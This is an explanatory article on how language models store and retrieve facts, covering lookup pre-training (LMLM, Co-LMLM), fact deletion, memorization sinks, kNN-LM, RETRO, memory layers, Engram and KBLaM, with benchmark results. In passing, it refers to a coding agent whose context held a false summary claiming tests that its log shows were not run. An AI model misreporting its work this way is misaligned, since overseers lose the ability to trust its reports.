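Engineers wrote the boiler manuals before the conversation began, so the manuals are independent of the chatbot's context when they enter the store. A chat memory is less independent, because its entries come from earlier conversations and sometimes from the model's own notes. Both stores persist after the conversation ends, but the model can use an entry only after software copies it into the context.

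Kale's results for GPT-5-mini show roughly where the remaining steps fail. Out of 100 questions about recent changes, the model answered about 68 correctly, failed to search on 12 or 13, and searched but still answered wrongly on about 19. Kale's annotators attributed roughly 17 of those 19 to a bad query or poor sources, and only about 2 to the model failing to use good evidence it had found. These are estimates, because the annotated sample doesn't quite match the other counts.

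Software can reduce the first two kinds of failure by searching for every question. Kale's fixed pipeline did this and raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 88%. The model's final answer still depends on its context, though, because other text in the prompt can outweigh the retrieved text. Kale's prompts were short and contained nothing that contradicted the search results, unlike the coding agent's context, which included a false summary.

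## Can a model be pre-trained to look facts up instead of memorising them?

Text retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so the facts and errors it learned in training remain. If a search finds nothing, the model can still answer from those weights. A group at Cornell University has tried pre-training models to learn language from ordinary text but look up names, dates and other particulars in a database.

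### Taking facts out of the training loss

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2026) describes the group's first design, LMLM. An earlier preprint, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025), explained the idea with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. Any reader can infer that he had a mother and was born somewhere, because this is true of other people too. But a model has to memorise his birth date, birthplace and mother's name one by one, because it can't infer them from what it knows about other people.

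To build the database, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small set of passages. They discarded the worst tenth of these annotations and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rest. That model annotated a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens, which produced 54.6 million entries. Each entry has an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769.

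In the annotated training text, a lookup comes just before each fact. The sentence about Napoleon becomes "Napoleon was born on", then a lookup containing the entity, the relation and the value, then the original words "August 15, 1769". Pre-training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of the looked-up value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. Inside the lookup, a bad prediction of the date therefore costs the model nothing, and training doesn't push the date into the weights. After the lookup, predictions of the date do count, but by then it is in the context and the model only has to copy it. Predictions of the entity and relation count too, so the model learns when to look something up and what to ask for.

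Once trained, the model generates lookups as part of its output. Software compares the requested entity and relation with those in the database by embedding similarity, and rejects any match with a similarity below 0.6.

Masking addresses a problem Houliston and colleagues found: their models memorized small databases that they could have queried. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on invented facts without masking, the loss on the values fell quickly, a sign that the models were memorizing them. With masking, the loss stayed high.

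The largest LMLM, with 382 million parameters, was much more accurate than a standard model trained on the same text. Its accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works, was 50.8%, compared with 22.7% for the standard model. Its FactScore, the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, was 31.9%, compared with 14.0%. Zhao and colleagues also tried putting only some of the facts in the database, starting with those that were hardest for the standard model to learn. Results improved as they moved more facts into the database.

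LMLM can only store facts that fit the form of an entity, a relation and a value, such as a birth date, but not an explanation of why a treaty failed. Zhao and colleagues considered storing questions and answers instead, but worried that the annotating model would invent facts. Lookups can also fail because the model words the entity or relation differently from the database, and every query makes the output longer.

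### One sentence through Co-LMLM

In *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the store holds phrases copied from documents instead of entries in a fixed format, and the model searches it with a vector taken from its own computation instead of a written query.

Their annotation instructions include this example: "Stefan Gierowski (21 May 1925 – 14 August 2022) was a Polish painter." Before training, one small model marks the facts in the sentence, including the birth date. Another writes a question for each fact, such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?", and a reworded answer, "May 21, 1925". Both models learned from 60,000 documents annotated by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model that marks facts only picks out positions in the existing text, so it can't invent a date, but it can mark the wrong words. Claude Opus 5 checked 790 annotations, with some manual review, and judged that 89% marked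 a real fact that wasn't a duplicate. In 76%, the marked phrase, the question and the answer were all acceptable.

The annotated text has a special token, the fact marker, just before each fact and a closing marker after it. Training then combines two losses. One is the usual next-token loss, with the facts masked out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

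$M$ contains the positions after each opening marker, up to and including the closing one, so Gierowski's birth date inside the markers adds nothing to the loss. The opening marker still counts toward the loss, because the model has to learn where to start a lookup.

The other loss teaches the model to search. At the opening marker, the network's last layer has computed a list of numbers, its hidden state, from "Stefan Gierowski (" and whatever came before. Call this vector $f$. The model hasn't read the date yet, so $f$ can represent what kind of fact should come next but not the fact itself. The model also reads the question about Gierowski's birth, followed by a special question marker, and its hidden state there is $q$. For a batch of $B$ such pairs, the contrastive loss is

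$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot q_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{f_i\cdot q_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{q_i\cdot f_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{q_i\cdot f_k/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction compares the Gierowski sentence with every question in the batch and is close to 1 if its own question is by far the most similar. The second compares the question with every sentence in the same way. The constant $\tau$, set at 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity. If the right question has a similarity of 0.8 and the only other question has 0.5, the first fraction is almost 0.99. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$.

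After training, the researchers build the index by running the model over the annotated corpus once more. For every fact, they store the hidden state at the opening marker as the key and the original phrase as the value, so the Gierowski entry pairs $f$ with "21 May 1925". They also link each entry to its source document. Wikipedia alone gives about 240 million entries, and adding a 90-billion-token sample of educational web pages brings the total to 2.2 billion.

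The questions don't go into the index. They are presumably meant to produce similar hidden states wherever the same fact comes next. If one document introduces Gierowski's birth date with an opening bracket and another with "the painter was born on", training pulls both hidden states towards the same question, and so towards each other.

Suppose someone asks the model about Gierowski and it generates "Stefan Gierowski was born on", followed by a fact marker. Software takes the hidden state at the marker, finds the most similar key in the index, and inserts that entry's phrase and a closing marker into the text. The model then continues and should restate the date in its own words, because the researchers remove the lookups before scoring. If no key has a similarity of at least 0.7, the model continues without a lookup and may answer from its weights.

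The conversation can't change what the index holds, but it can change which entry is retrieved, because the hidden state depends on all of the preceding text. A person can read LMLM's query and see that the model looked up Napoleon's birth date. Co-LMLM's query isn't readable, though the returned phrase and its source are, so it is harder to tell whether misleading text in the context affected the search.

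### Results at 360 million parameters

Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM with a standard model and a rebuilt, stronger LMLM. All three had 360 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia. The lookup models' stores came from the same text, so they contained nothing the standard model hadn't had a chance to learn. TriviaQA consists of general trivia questions, and T-REx consists of factual statements for a model to complete. All scores are percentages.

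| Model | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA | TriviaQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3 | 16.2 | 7.5 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| LMLM, rebuilt | 5.6 | 26.6 | 15.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 21.2 | 46.5 | 31.4 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookup disabled | 0.7 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

The gains are large on everything except T-REx, where the difference from the standard model is within the margin of error. Disabling lookup removes nearly all of the advantage on the three sets of questions, which is good evidence that the facts are in the store and not in the weights. On FactScore, however, Co-LMLM scores 18.7 even without lookup, against the standard model's 10.0. FactScore measures the share of claims that are correct, so one possible reason is that a model with fewer facts in its weights makes vaguer claims.

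Moving facts out of the weights had little effect on general language ability. On five tests of language understanding, Co-LMLM averaged 40.6% and the standard model 41.8%. In versions trained mainly on web text, the averages were 55.1% and 55.0% respectively.

Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that writes its query as an ordinary question. It scored 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 21.7% for the matching Co-LMLM, and took 13 times as long to form each query. The hidden state seems to be a much better query than a written question, although the written-question version searched with a separate, general-purpose embedding model, which could account for part of the difference.

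### How lookups fail

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers from the web-trained Co-LMLM, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of these, the model looked for the answer but the search returned the wrong entry. In 12, the model never looked up the fact in question. In the remaining one, it had the right entry but failed to use it. Judging by this small sample, the model almost always follows what it retrieves, as it was trained to do. However, the prompts were short questions that contained nothing to contradict the entry.

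Because the model follows the store so closely, a wrong entry can lead it to a wrong answer. Asked who directed *The Photo*, a film by Hossein Shahabi, the model retrieved the name of a cinematographer, Philip Tannura. It then described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine published monthly in Québec from June 1952. Most of these details came from the store, which holds phrases copied from real documents, but the answer is still a confabulation. A person could trace each retrieved phrase to its source and find the mistake, which isn't possible with a false statement generated from the weights.

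In another example, the model was asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*. It looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter. When the researchers forced a lookup straight after the question, the search returned the right name.

Forcing a lookup before every answer raised nearly all of the scores. The largest gain was 9.3 points, for a 135-million-parameter Co-LMLM on T-REx. The web-trained 360-million-parameter model went from 21.7% to 27.6% on SimpleQA Verified. So even a model that learned to search throughout pre-training sometimes answers without a lookup when one would have helped, much like the chat assistants in Kale's tests. But forced lookups also introduced errors. Across all of PopQA, they corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct answers wrong.

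The scores on short questions count only correct answers, so they don't show how often the models confabulated and how often they gave no answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that a missing fact causes a failed lookup that software can detect, and this is an advantage over recall from weights. A developer could make the system output "I don't know" whenever no entry is similar enough. Co-LMLM instead falls back on its weights, which were deliberately trained to hold few facts, so its guess is likely to be wrong. A similarity threshold also can't catch cases like *The Photo*, where the search returns a wrong entry that is similar enough to pass.

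### Comparisons with larger models and with retrieval

The paper claims that Co-LMLM, a model with 360 million parameters, matches GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified and beats Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compares Co-LMLM's score of 21.7% with scores from a public leaderboard. But the larger models answered from their weights, while Co-LMLM could search 240 million entries, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would compare if all of them could look things up. Co-LMLM also scored far below the best models answering from weights alone, such as Gemini 3 Pro at 72.1%.

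A fairer comparison is with an ordinary small model that can also search. In an appendix, Feldman and colleagues gave models of the same size four 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, retrieved with the word-matching method BM25. SmolLM2, a publicly available model, was trained on about 40 times as much data as the other two.

| Model (360 million parameters) | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA | TriviaQA | T-REx |
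|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.4 | 22.7 | 25.4 | 45.8 |
| SmolLM2 with RAG | 17.9 | 36.9 | 52.2 | 86.7 |
| Standard, web-trained | 1.3 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 50.5 |
| Standard, web-trained, with RAG | 15.3 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM, web-trained | 21.7 | 50.6 | 36.9 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, web-trained, with RAG | 27.8 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 86.5 |

Adding basic search (RAG) raises SmolLM2's score on SimpleQA Verified from 1.4% to 17.9%, so most of Co-LMLM's lead over models without a store comes from having a store at all. Co-LMLM still leads SmolLM2 with RAG by 3.8 points, but this is modest given the 2.6-point margin of error on Co-LMLM's own score. On PopQA the lead is a convincing 14 points, which suggests that pre-trained lookup is especially useful for obscure subjects.

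RAG does much better on TriviaQA and T-REx. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern on T-REx with LMLM. They point out that T-REx statements come verbatim from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia almost always finds the source. A retrieved passage also gives the model surrounding information, while a Co-LMLM entry is usually just a name, a date or a short phrase.

Combining Co-LMLM with RAG gives the best results on SimpleQA Verified and PopQA. Feldman and colleagues consider this promising, with passages supplying background and the store supplying facts that developers can edit. On SimpleQA Verified, however, the combination scores 27.8%, barely higher than the 27.6% Co-LMLM reached with forced lookup. Some of the benefit of adding RAG may come from ensuring that a search happens.

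All of these models are very small by current standards, and the tests mostly cover the sort of facts in Wikipedia. Small models also have trouble using long passages, which may have held back the RAG results. Nobody has shown that pre-trained lookup offers the same advantage in a large model that is good at using retrieved text.

Fine-tuning can also cause problems for Co-LMLM. The keys in its index are hidden states, and fine-tuning changes the model's hidden states, so they may no longer match the old keys. Developers could recompute all the keys after each round of fine-tuning, but with billions of entries this would take a lot of computation. Feldman and colleagues leave the problem open. LMLM's keys are written words, so they don't depend on one version of the weights.

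### Deleting a fact by deleting its entry

If a fact exists only in the store, a developer can correct or remove it by editing or deleting its entry. Both groups of researchers tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark built around 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. In these tests, the aim was to make a model forget 5% of the authors and keep everything else. TOFU compares the result with a "retain model", whose training data included only the other 95% of the authors. A method succeeds if a statistical test can't distinguish the two models' behaviour on the forgotten questions.

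For Co-LMLM, the researchers added facts about the authors to the store, fine-tuned the model on the annotated text, and then deleted the entries for the authors it was supposed to forget. The model passed the test without further training or harm to its other abilities. LMLM passed in the same way. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a leading method that removes facts by further training, made the model worse on authors it was supposed to remember.

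A model can pass the test and still retain traces of the facts, because passing means only that the researchers found no significant difference. Invented authors are also an easy case. They appear only in the benchmark, so the developer knows exactly which entries to delete. A real person's birth date may appear in dozens of documents, and in Co-LMLM each mention can be a separate entry. If the developer misses one, the model may still find the date. The weights may also hold facts that the annotating models failed to mark, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

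Deletion doesn't teach a model to abstain either. The retain model was never trained on the forgotten authors and may well invent answers about them, so a model that invents similar answers after deletion would also pass the comparison.

### Separating knowledge but keeping it in the weights

Developers can also make facts removable while keeping them in the model. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first show why removal is hard after ordinary training. They trained a model on short stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each, and then tried to remove the neurons that held the repeated stories. This damaged the model's general ability more than it did when the repeated text was random tokens. The model had apparently memorized natural text with the same parts of the network it used for language in general.

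Their solution is to set aside some neurons as "sinks". Each time a text appears in training, the same small group of sinks is active and the other sinks are switched off. All texts share the remaining neurons. Details of a text build up in its sinks because few other texts use them, whereas training on other texts keeps overwriting those details in the shared neurons. Patterns common to many texts build up in the shared neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen texts. General performance matched that of a standard model.

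Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended this to individual sources. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and the article's title determined which 100 sinks were active. Any two articles therefore had only about one sink per layer in common.

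When the researchers turned off an article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most of the facts that appeared only in the original article but kept those that other articles also contained. This closely matched a model retrained without the article. In a similar test with the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning on part of the text undid NPO within ten steps, while the model with its sinks off relearned the books no faster than a model that had never seen them.

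This could be a good way to meet a publisher's demand to remove a book, but it does little about confabulation. The model recalled facts about as well as a standard one, and it still generated every answer from its weights. A sink also has no readable entry that a person could check the answer against. Adding a new fact still requires more training.

Sinks also depend on finding the right source. In the Wikipedia tests, the researchers told the model which article's sinks to use. In ordinary use, another component would have to choose among 6 million articles for each question, and it could choose the wrong one.

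## How can a network read a memory through its internal layers instead of as text?

Co-LMLM searches its store with a hidden state, but it still inserts the phrase it finds into the text. Other designs feed stored information into the network's layers or mix it into the output probabilities, without putting it in the context window. This saves context space. Whether it also protects a stored fact from false statements in the prompt depends on what determines how much weight each entry gets. What the entries are also matters, because in several of these designs they are just numbers adjusted during training to improve the model's predictions.

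### Mixing in predictions from stored text

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced kNN-LM, which combines a language model with a nearest-neighbour search. The researchers ran a trained model over a body of text once and saved a key and a value for every token. The key is a vector of 1,024 numbers that the model's last layer computes from the text before the token, and the value is the token itself. They reasoned that it is easier to learn which pieces of text are similar than to learn to predict the next word. For example, an English speaker knows that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have much the same continuations, even if they don't know any of his books.

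When the model generates text, software finds the 1,024 stored keys closest to the vector for the current text. Each neighbour adds weight to the token that followed it, and close neighbours add more. The system then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y) \propto \sum_{i\,:\,v_i = y} e^{-d_i}, \qquad p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

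Here $d_i$ is the squared distance to neighbour $i$, $v_i$ is its token, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets.

Suppose the text so far is "The gallery is in" and the search returns only three neighbours. "Lyon" followed two of them, at distances 1 and 2, and "Paris" followed the third, at distance 2. The neighbour at distance 1 has weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and the other two have weight $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ each, so the store gives Lyon 79% and Paris 21%. The model alone gives Lyon 10% and Paris 60%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the mixture gives Lyon 27% and Paris 50%, so Paris is still more likely. With $\lambda = 0.65$, Lyon becomes more likely, at 55% to 35%. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the store held the model's own training text, and 0.65 when it held a different kind of text.

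Because $\lambda$ is the same for every token, nothing in the prompt can reduce the weight the system gives the store, though the prompt still determines which neighbours the search finds. A low $\lambda$ also limits the store's influence, even when all the neighbours agree. If all three had pointed to Lyon, the mixture at 0.25 would still have favoured Paris, by 45% to about 33%.

Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. On Wikipedia text, a store built from the model's own training data reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. A model trained on 100 million tokens reached 13.73 with a store of 3 billion tokens, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. The gains were typically largest for rare patterns such as names and facts.

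However, not all of the improvement comes from looking things up. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of it without retrieval, by combining two of the model's own internal representations. It also found that an approximate search worked better than an exact one, which suggests that the main benefit doesn't come from finding the right record.

Still, kNN-LM's entries come from real documents, so a developer who saves each entry's position can read the passages behind a prediction. The developer can also swap in a different store without further training. Correcting one fact is harder, because the store has an entry for every token of every passage that mentions the fact.

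RETRO, the system in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), reads retrieved passages inside the network. It divides the text into chunks and searches a database for passages similar to each one. A second network, the encoder, converts the passages into vectors. Some of the main network's layers then read these vectors through cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention except that the keys and values come from the passages instead of the text. As *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) explains, predictions in one chunk draw on passages found for the previous chunk.

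A person can read, check and replace RETRO's passages. But the encoder that turns them into vectors for the model's layers also takes in the model's activations for the chunk that prompted the search, so the same passage can produce different vectors in different conversations.

### Replacing the store with weights

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *MLP Memory* that a store with an entry for every token takes up 40 terabytes for 5 billion tokens. They replaced it with a billion-parameter network that takes up 4 gigabytes. To train this network, they built the large store and recorded $p_{\text{kNN}}$ at each position in the text, leaving out that position's own entry. The network then learned to produce the same probabilities directly from the model's hidden state. The system mixes the network's output with the language model's, as kNN-LM does, but without searching a store.

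Attaching the network to Mistral-7B, an open model, raised scores on five sets of questions by an average of 12.3% relative to the model alone. The combined system started answering 2.5 times as fast as a RAG system. Accuracy on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, rose by about 10 points on dialogue and question answering and by 2 points on summaries.

MLP Memory may well reduce confabulation, but it keeps no record of which documents led to a prediction. In kNN-LM, a developer can list the documents that made "Lyon" likely. MLP Memory was trained on the same kind of list but doesn't store it, so if one of the documents was wrong, the network has no corresponding entry to correct. A developer would have to fix the document, recompute the targets and train again.

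Apple's hierarchical memories also keep knowledge as weights. A small model fetches a block of extra weights from a much larger bank, depending on what the text is about. A developer can see which block the model fetched but can't read the facts in it.

### Searching a million slots

Meta's researchers put the table inside the network. In a standard transformer, each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced a few of these feed-forward networks with memory layers. A memory layer has $N$ slots, each with a key and a value. For a query $q$, computed from the current token's hidden state, it does the following:

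$$I = \text{top-}k(Kq), \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I\, q), \qquad y = s\,V_I$$

The layer compares the query $q$ with the keys $K$, selects the set $I$ of the $k$ best-matching slots, and combines their values, weighted by $s$, as attention does. Unlike attention, which computes its keys and values from the text in the context, this layer stores them as parameters that are learned in training and fixed afterwards.

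With a million slots, comparing the query with every key for every token would be far too slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) had already solved this problem. The layer stores two sets of 1,024 half-keys, $a_1, \dots, a_{1024}$ and $b_1, \dots, b_{1024}$. Every pair makes one full key, so there are $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 = 1{,}048{,}576$ slots. The layer also cuts the query into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the score of slot $(i,j)$ is then a simple sum:

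$$q \cdot k_{ij} = q_1 \cdot a_i + q_2 \cdot b_j$$

Scoring all the half-keys takes 2,048 comparisons of half-length vectors instead of more than a million comparisons of full-length ones. To find the best four slots, the layer keeps the best four half-keys from each set and adds the two scores in each of the 16 combinations. This can't miss a slot that belongs in the top four, because if a slot's $a$ half-key were only the fifth best, each of the four better ones, joined to the same $b$ half-key, would make a slot with a higher score. The method scales well because doubling the number of half-keys quadruples the number of slots.

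The table shows scores on two sets of factual questions. Natural Questions scores are the percentage of exact answers, and TriviaQA scores also give credit for partial matches. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other models on 1 trillion.

| Model | Memory slots | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | None | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 1 million | 13.7 | 42.9 |
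| 1.3 billion parameters | 64 million | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | None | 25.1 | 64.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 25.2 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 million | 27.1 | 68.2 |

With 64 million slots, the small model comes close on TriviaQA to Llama 2, which took ten times as much computation to train. The slots hold 128 billion parameters, so the saving is in computation, not size. Berges and colleagues claim that memory layers improve factual accuracy by over 100%. The small model improved that much on Natural Questions, but the 8-billion-parameter model improved by only about 7% on each question set and did slightly worse on one of the two coding tests.

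Like Co-LMLM's scores, these don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, and Berges and colleagues mention fewer hallucinations only as a hope for future work.

Training, rather than a person, fills the slots in a memory layer, adjusting their numbers to improve next-token prediction. The layer's output blends several slots, and the three memory layers in the main design share one pool of slots, so a single slot may serve different purposes at different depths. The memory can raise accuracy, but its slots are not records of anything, so even if a person worked out what a slot contributes, there would be no source to check it against.

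### How Engram finds and weighs an entry

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a table from DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the V3 and R1 models. Its entries are also vectors learned during training, but the model looks them up by the exact tokens it has just read rather than by similarity.

At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. It first merges tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. Even so, there are about a quadrillion possible sequences of three tokens, far too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed calculations that turn a sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row, so in the main model Engram applies eight hash functions to each sequence, each with its own table.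 Two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in all eight. With two sequences per position and eight tables for each, Engram retrieves 16 rows and joins them into one long vector $e_t$.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate Engram's purpose with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Earlier research decoded what a standard model represents at the word "Wales" and found a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, a royal title by the fourth, and Diana only in the sixth. Engram can supply a vector for "Princess of Wales" at the second layer, which leaves later layers free for other work. If each word is one token, though, the address doesn't include "Diana". Other women have held the title, so the rest of the network still has to work out which one the text means.

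Because the address depends on so few tokens, a false statement earlier in the conversation can't change which rows the model reads. That is close to the property that a check needs, where the context may choose the question but not the answer. The next step gives much of this independence away. Engram computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from $e_t$ and multiplies the value by a gate $\alpha_t$:

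$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t) \cdot \text{norm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \tilde{v}_t = \alpha_t\, v_t$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard length. The important term is $h_t$, the model's hidden state at this position, which already contains information from the whole context through attention. The gate opens and lets the value into the network when $h_t$ and $k_t$ point in similar directions, and closes when they point in opposite directions.

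A small change in the angle between the two vectors can open or close the gate most of the way. In the 27-billion-parameter model, each vector has $d = 2{,}560$ numbers. If we ignore any learned scaling, the fraction in the formula equals $\sqrt{2{,}560} \approx 51$ times the cosine of the angle. A cosine of 0.05, which is nearly a right angle, opens the gate to 93%, while a cosine of −0.05 closes it to 7%.

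The context can therefore suppress an entry, as Cheng and colleagues intended. They write that if the retrieved memory contradicts the current context, the gate tends towards zero and suppresses the "noise". By noise they mean traces of an unrelated phrase left in a row by a hash collision, and words with several meanings. This is sensible for predicting text, but it would be a serious flaw in a source of truth, because a record is most useful when it contradicts the context. If a row somehow held the coding agent's log entry, "tests: not run", the gate would be most likely to close when the context contained the false summary.

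This is an inference from the formula, since Cheng and colleagues didn't test the gate on conflicting facts. In their examples, it opens mostly at the end of names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Removing the gate was among the three changes that hurt the model's predictions most, so developers can't simply leave it out.

### What Engram's table contributes

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Most of the parameters are therefore idle at any moment, and adding more requires little extra computation. Cheng and colleagues varied how these idle parameters were divided between experts and Engram's table, while keeping the total size and the computation per token fixed. Predictions were best with about 20 to 25% of the idle parameters in the table,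 and worse with more or less than that. Models with about 60% in the table did roughly as well as models with none.

They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. The 26.7-billion-parameter model with a table has 55 experts to choose from instead of 72, which frees parameters for the table. In the results below, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

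| | Experts only | With a 5.7-billion-parameter table | With an 18.5-billion-parameter table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

At equal size, Engram's table added 5 points on reasoning but only 0.2 on PopQA, whose questions about obscure people and works should benefit most from a store of facts. Co-LMLM's lookup nearly tripled a small model's PopQA score. Engram seems to help mainly by reducing the processing the network has to do. In one comparison, the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without a table. The Engram model was also better at finding planted facts in long texts, scoring 97.0% on one test, up from 84.2%, perhaps because attention has fewer stock phrases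 to process.

Another test, by Cheng and colleagues, seems to point the other way. They switched off only the table's output in a trained model. The model kept just 29 to 44% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge, with the largest drop on TriviaQA. It kept 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the model stores its factual knowledge mainly in the table.

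The result shows that the finished model depends on its memory table for factual questions, but it is weaker evidence that the table stores the facts themselves. If the model in the table above kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, it would score about 15%, yet a model of the same size that never had a memory table scores 48.8%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that switching off the memory table creates a situation that never occurred in training. They don't test another explanation, which is that the network relies on the memory table to recognise names. Without it, the later layers might be unable to identify who a question is about, even if they hold the answer.

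Nobody can read a fact directly from the table, because its rows contain vectors. A developer can compute which rows "Princess of Wales" leads to, which a memory layer doesn't offer. But other phrases share those rows, and the effects of changing one would be hard to predict.

Engram's predictable addresses do keep its computing overhead low. The tokens alone determine which rows are needed, so software can fetch them from ordinary computer memory while the first layers are still running. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed two test models by less than 3%. DeepSeek has since used the design in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists Engram among the model's "efficient architectural extensions". The evidence supports that description better than it supports calling Engram a source of facts.

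### Facts that attention can read

A person can write the entries in *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024), a system from Microsoft. The entries start as a list of facts, each with a name, a property and a value. For example, the purpose of a relief valve is to release water when the pressure is too high. A separate sentence encoder turns "The purpose of the relief valve" into one vector and the explanation into another. Small trained adapters then convert these vectors into a key and a value sized for the language model's attention layers. Each fact adds one key-value pair per layer, as a single token would.

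The tokens of the user's question attend to these pairs and to the earlier text at the same time. With $M$ facts, the output for token $n$ is

$$y_n = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{w}_{n,m}}\, \tilde{v}_m + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_{n,i}}\, v_i}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{w}_{n,m}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_{n,i}}}$$

where the terms with a tilde belong to the facts and the others to the text. The $w$'s measure how well the token's query matches each key. Removing the facts leaves the ordinary attention formula.

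Facts don't attend to each other, which limits the computation. With 10,000 facts and a question of 50 tokens, a layer computes about $10{,}050 \times 50$ scores, or half a million. If each fact were 30 tokens of text in the prompt, every token would have to attend to the others, and the layer would compute tens of billions of scores. In the experiments, KBLaM handled more than 10,000 facts on one graphics processor, while pasting the facts into the prompt used up the memory after 200. *AtlasKV* (2025) adapts the method so that the resources needed grow with the cube root of the number of facts. A thousand times as many facts would then need about ten times the resources.

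The adapters were trained on about 120,000 invented facts, while the original model's weights stayed frozen. The facts' values were unrelated to their names, so the model couldn't guess them and had to read the memory. Because the system learned how to read facts rather than the facts themselves, a developer can add, change or delete a fact by recomputing a single pair. The developer can also inspect the attention shares to see which facts the model used. In a middle layer, the right fact usually had the largest share. The model did worse on facts from real company emails, which were worded very differently from the training data, but still better than with no facts.

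KBLaM also learned to abstain, because its training included questions that no fact in the store could answer, for which the correct response was an apology for not finding relevant information. Wang and colleagues tested it on sets of 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable. As the store grew, the model recognised the unanswerable questions about as well as before, but it refused more of the answerable ones. When the facts were pasted into the prompt instead, the same happened sooner. The unanswerable questions seem to have been unrelated to anything in the store. Asking about a valve in the store, but for a property that nobody had recorded, would be a harder and more realistic test.

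The unnecessary refusals may come from a correction that KBLaM applies to large stores. The combined weight of thousands of facts would otherwise overwhelm the user's question, so KBLaM multiplies each fact's weight by $100/M$, where $M$ is the number of facts in the store. In a store of 10,000 facts, every weight shrinks a hundredfold, including the relevant fact's. That fact then needs a match score higher by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to carry the same weight as in a store of 100. Wang and colleagues don't say whether this causes the refusals.

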